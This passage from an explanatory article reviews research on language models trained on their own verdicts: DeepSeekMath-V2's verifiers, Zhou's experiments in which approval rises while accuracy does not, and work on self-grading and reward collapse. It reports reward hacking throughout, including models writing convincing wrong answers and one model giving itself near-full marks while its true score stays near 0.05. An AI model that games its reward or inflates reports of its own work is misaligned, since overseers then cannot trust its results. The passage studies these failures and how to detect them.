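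Performance improved much less in mathematics and reasoning than in writing and general knowledge. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) likewise describes the earlier self-rewarding methods as performing poorly in mathematics.

In 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot used self-judging on a larger scale to train its open-weight model Kimi K2. According to Moonshot, the model judged its own work against rubrics on tasks with no checkable answer, such as writing a research report. It first learned to judge from a mix of public and in-house preference data. During training, Moonshot kept updating the judge with results from tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and competitive programming, hoping that this would also improve its judgment on other tasks.

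In July 2025, K2 ranked first among open models and fifth overall on a public leaderboard based on users' blind votes. That ranking reflects all of K2's training, so it can't show how much the self-judging contributed.

### A verifier for proofs

DeepSeekMath-V2 provides stronger evidence, because experts checked its final results. Shao and colleagues wanted a model that could write mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer to compare with a key. They first had mathematicians score proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed), and trained a verifier to predict the scores. The verifier's reward was $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s'$ was its score and $s$ was the experts' score.

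A verifier could earn the full reward by giving a bad proof a 0 and inventing flaws to justify it. The mathematicians therefore also scored the verifier's critiques, and the researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those scores. Including the meta-verifier's score in the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the critiques from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the meta-verifier itself. The verifier scored proofs as accurately as before.

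The model that wrote proofs also had to assess them. Its reward, leaving out a check on the format, was

$$0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\,m$$

Here $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the model gave itself, and $m$ is the quality of its self-assessment. If the proof is fatally flawed ($s = 0$) and the model also scores it 0 and explains the flaw well, the reward is 0.24. If the model rates the same proof as perfect, it gets no reward. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment gets a reward of 1. The model therefore gets the highest reward by finding and fixing its mistakes before it finishes.

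In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced the mathematicians' labels. The verifier examined each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked any flaws it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed none of them, the proof counted as correct. This method works well if the verifier misses flaws at random. If each examination has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of 64 independent examinations will find it. But repetition doesn't help with a flaw that the verifier always overlooks. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment.

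The final model both wrote and checked proofs. With a lot of computing power, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded the proofs, so these results don't depend on the model's evaluation of its own work.

All three projects used some evidence from outside the model: human rankings, checkable answers or expert scores.

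### When approval rises and accuracy doesn't

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested what happens when a model is trained on its own verdicts without access to correct answers. In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each grade-school mathematics problem and judged them itself. DPO then trained it to prefer answers it had accepted to answers it had rejected. After two rounds, Zhou checked the model's answers to 1,319 new questions against the answer key.

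The judge approved 71.6% of the answers before training and 93.8% afterwards, while true accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. These are averages over three training runs. In a smaller test, the pattern held for five rounds.

On 128 of the questions, Zhou used the original judge throughout. It accepted 65% of the wrong answers before training and 89% afterwards, so the increase was not simply due to the judge becoming more lenient. The new wrong answers were neatly presented and shorter on average than the old ones, but their arithmetic was wrong.

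A control experiment also used DPO but rewarded answers that matched the answer key. The judge's approval rose no faster than accuracy, which increased by about 3 percentage points. The inflation therefore came from training on the judge's verdicts, not from DPO itself.

### How large can the gap get?

The difference between approval and accuracy has a simple upper limit. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right, $f$ the chance that the judge accepts a wrong answer, and $m$ the chance that it rejects a right one. The judge's approval rate $p$ combines the right answers it accepts and the wrong answers it accepts:

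$$p = a(1-m) + (1-a)f$$

Subtracting the accuracy gives

$$p - a = (1-a)f - am \;\le\; 1-a$$

The last step holds because $f$ can't exceed 1 and $am$ can't be negative. A judge can overstate accuracy only by accepting wrong answers, so the overstatement can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. Since training barely changed accuracy, Zhou calculates the limit from the accuracy before training.

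| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics without reasoning | 21% | 79 points | 74 points |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics without reasoning | 32% | 68 points | 62 points |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics with reasoning | 84% | 16 points | 9 points |
| Qwen3-4B, questions about common misconceptions | 89% | 11 points | −4 points |

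The limit comes from arithmetic alone, so it doesn't show how close a system will get to it. In the experiments, training pushed the gap almost to the limit when accuracy was low, but the gap was small or absent when accuracy was high.

Accuracy was low partly because Zhou required answers in a short format and switched off extended reasoning, in order to create many wrong answers on an easy task. A developer would normally let the model reason, which would remove most of the danger on these problems. The results are more relevant to tasks that are difficult for a model even when it reasons.

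In a programming example with reasoning switched on and no training, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and used its own verdicts to choose which one to submit. With a single program per problem, approval exceeded the true success rate by 20 percentage points. With 16 to choose from, the gap was 59 points, because approval rose while the share of submitted programs that passed the tests hardly changed (27% to 29%).

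### Why three judges weren't enough

Adding judges from other companies did not solve the problem in Zhou's test. Zhou had three models from different families, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, judge the trained model's answers, and accepted an answer only if all three approved it. In the most favourable of the three training runs, the group accepted 44% of wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards. Across all three runs, it accepted an average of 65% after training.

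Individually, the three judges accepted 91%, 57% and 92% of the wrong answers in that run. If their mistakes were independent, all three would accept a wrong answer

$$0.91 \times 0.57 \times 0.92 \approx 47\%$$

of the time. The actual figure of 55% was higher because the judges tended to accept the same answers. Even independent judges would have let through nearly half, because each was so easy to convince.

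Zhou's explanation is that all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. If each judge is more likely to accept an answer as its plausibility rises, then so are at least two of the three, and so are all three together. The same is true of any voting rule in which an extra approval counts in an answer's favour. The wrong answers had become more plausible to judges in general, even though the training had used only Qwen's verdicts.

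Using the group's unanimous verdict as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers the group accepted from 41% to 73%. A larger Qwen model not used in training accepted 85%, up from 56%. Taking the lowest score from several reward models had worked better in the best-of-n experiments described earlier, but combining models cautiously helps only if at least one of them detects the error.

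### Answering before judging

The judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer before comparing it with the candidate answer, and then accept only a match. On 128 questions, the share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 71.9% to 1.2%. Zhou had already told the judge with the higher rate to solve the problem itself and to reject the answer if uncertain. Both judges could see the candidate answer throughout.

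An independent judge accepts a wrong answer only if it makes exactly the same mistake. This can't happen more often than the judge is wrong, so

$$f \le 1 - (\text{the judge's own accuracy})$$

Qwen3-4B could solve 93% of these problems as a judge, so if it solved them independently of the candidate answer, it would accept at most 7% of wrong answers. The judge that accepted 71.9% of them had therefore either not solved the problem or let the candidate answer influence its solution.

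Some of the improvement may come from extra reasoning rather than from the order of the steps. The model solved about 20% of the problems in the short answer format, so a judge that solves 93% must be working under much better conditions. In a later experiment with a Gemma policy, the judge that solved problems for itself could write up to 2,048 tokens, compared with 256 for the ordinary judge.

Zhou also took training rewards from a judge that solved each problem without seeing the candidate answer. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, so approval could not diverge from accuracy. But the policy's accuracy in mathematics stayed about the same, even with this more trustworthy reward.

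Another limitation is that the judge must be able to do the task itself. On the programming problems, committing to a solution first reduced an 8-billion-parameter judge's overstatement from 38 to 23 percentage points, but increased a 1.7-billion-parameter judge's from 59 to 64. The method also requires answers that can be compared exactly, so it doesn't suit tasks like writing short stories, where two good responses may have almost nothing in common.

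All the models had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and even in these models the inflation didn't always occur. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, approval rose without any gain in accuracy in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two.

### Overconfidence or an inflated grade?

A model in Zhou's experiments could raise its reward only by writing answers that its judge would accept. If the reward is the grade a model gives itself, the model can raise it by writing a higher grade. Manipulating the measurement of the reward instead of doing the task is called wireheading.

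In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) separated this effect from ordinary overconfidence. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on arithmetic, on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and on summarising news articles in one sentence. The table describes their three conditions. Inflation is the model's average grade minus its average true score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

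| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What determines the reward? | Inflation on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | True score | Not applicable |
| Honest | Yes | True score | About 0.55 |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade | About 0.92 |

The last two conditions used the same instructions, so the difference of about 0.37 comes from letting the grade determine the reward. The remaining 0.55 appeared even though a high grade did not increase the reward. On arithmetic and film reviews, where answers are clearly right or wrong, models in the Honest condition inflated their grades little or not at all.

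The figure of 0.55 probably exaggerates overconfidence. The true score for a summary measured how many of its words and phrases overlapped with a reference summary, so a good summary can score low by using different words. Models trained on that score averaged only about 0.20. If a model gave a good summary with a true score of 0.20 a grade of 0.75, it would count as inflating the grade by 0.55. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between the two conditions, because both used the same measure.

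A model whose summary would score 0.20 if graded honestly can get a reward of 1 by giving itself full marks, whatever it writes. In the Selfgrade condition, Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while its true score stayed at about 0.05. Mistral also inflated its grades but still got 75% of arithmetic problems right, so a model can learn to solve problems and inflate its grades at the same time.

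DeepSeekMath-V2 also graded itself during training, but its reward depended on whether its grade agreed with the verifier's, so it got no reward for giving a bad proof full marks. Africa and Ting tested two small models and one simple form of manipulation. They warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when the grades don't affect its reward, for example to influence whether its developers deploy it.

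### A few true answers

Training on a model's own verdicts can work very well for a while. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on grade-school mathematics without using correct answers. The same model that wrote each solution then read it with the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes".

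Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when the researchers rewarded correct answers instead. The model in this experiment was free to reason, which may explain why the result seems to contradict Zhou's. It could probably already solve the problems, and approval from a reasonably good judge was enough to make it do so more often. Zhou's policy had to answer in the short format, and even rewards based on the answer key improved it very little.

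Rentschler and Roberts then kept training long after accuracy had levelled off. The reward continued to rise, but accuracy collapsed. The solutions became formulaic. In some, the model only asserted that logic allowed no other answer, and in others it repeated the final answer again and again. Stopping early would avoid the collapse, but choosing when to stop requires some known correct answers, because the reward does not show when accuracy starts to fall. Averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse.

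Showing the evaluator the correct answer for a small share of the questions did prevent it. Accuracy stayed stable with correct answers for 10% of the questions, but declined slightly with answers for only 1%.

The logarithm may help explain why so few answers were enough. Suppose a wrong but convincing solution gets a probability of 0.99 when the evaluator doesn't know the answer and 0.0001 when it does. A correct solution gets 0.95 and nearly 1. With the answer available for 1% of questions, the average rewards are

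$$\text{convincing: } 0.99\log 0.99 + 0.01\log 0.0001 \approx -0.10$$

$$\text{correct: } 0.99\log 0.95 + 0.01\log 1 \approx -0.05$$

The correct solution gets a higher reward because the logarithm heavily penalizes a confident "No". If the reward were the probability itself, the convincing solution would get a higher reward, 0.98 to 0.95. The numbers in both cases are invented, and the example would need more of them to cover an evaluator that sometimes accepts a wrong answer even when shown the right one.

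The equivalent for the billing agent would be for the maintainers to properly test a small, random share of its patches during training. They can't infer from an experiment on school mathematics whether 1% would be enough.
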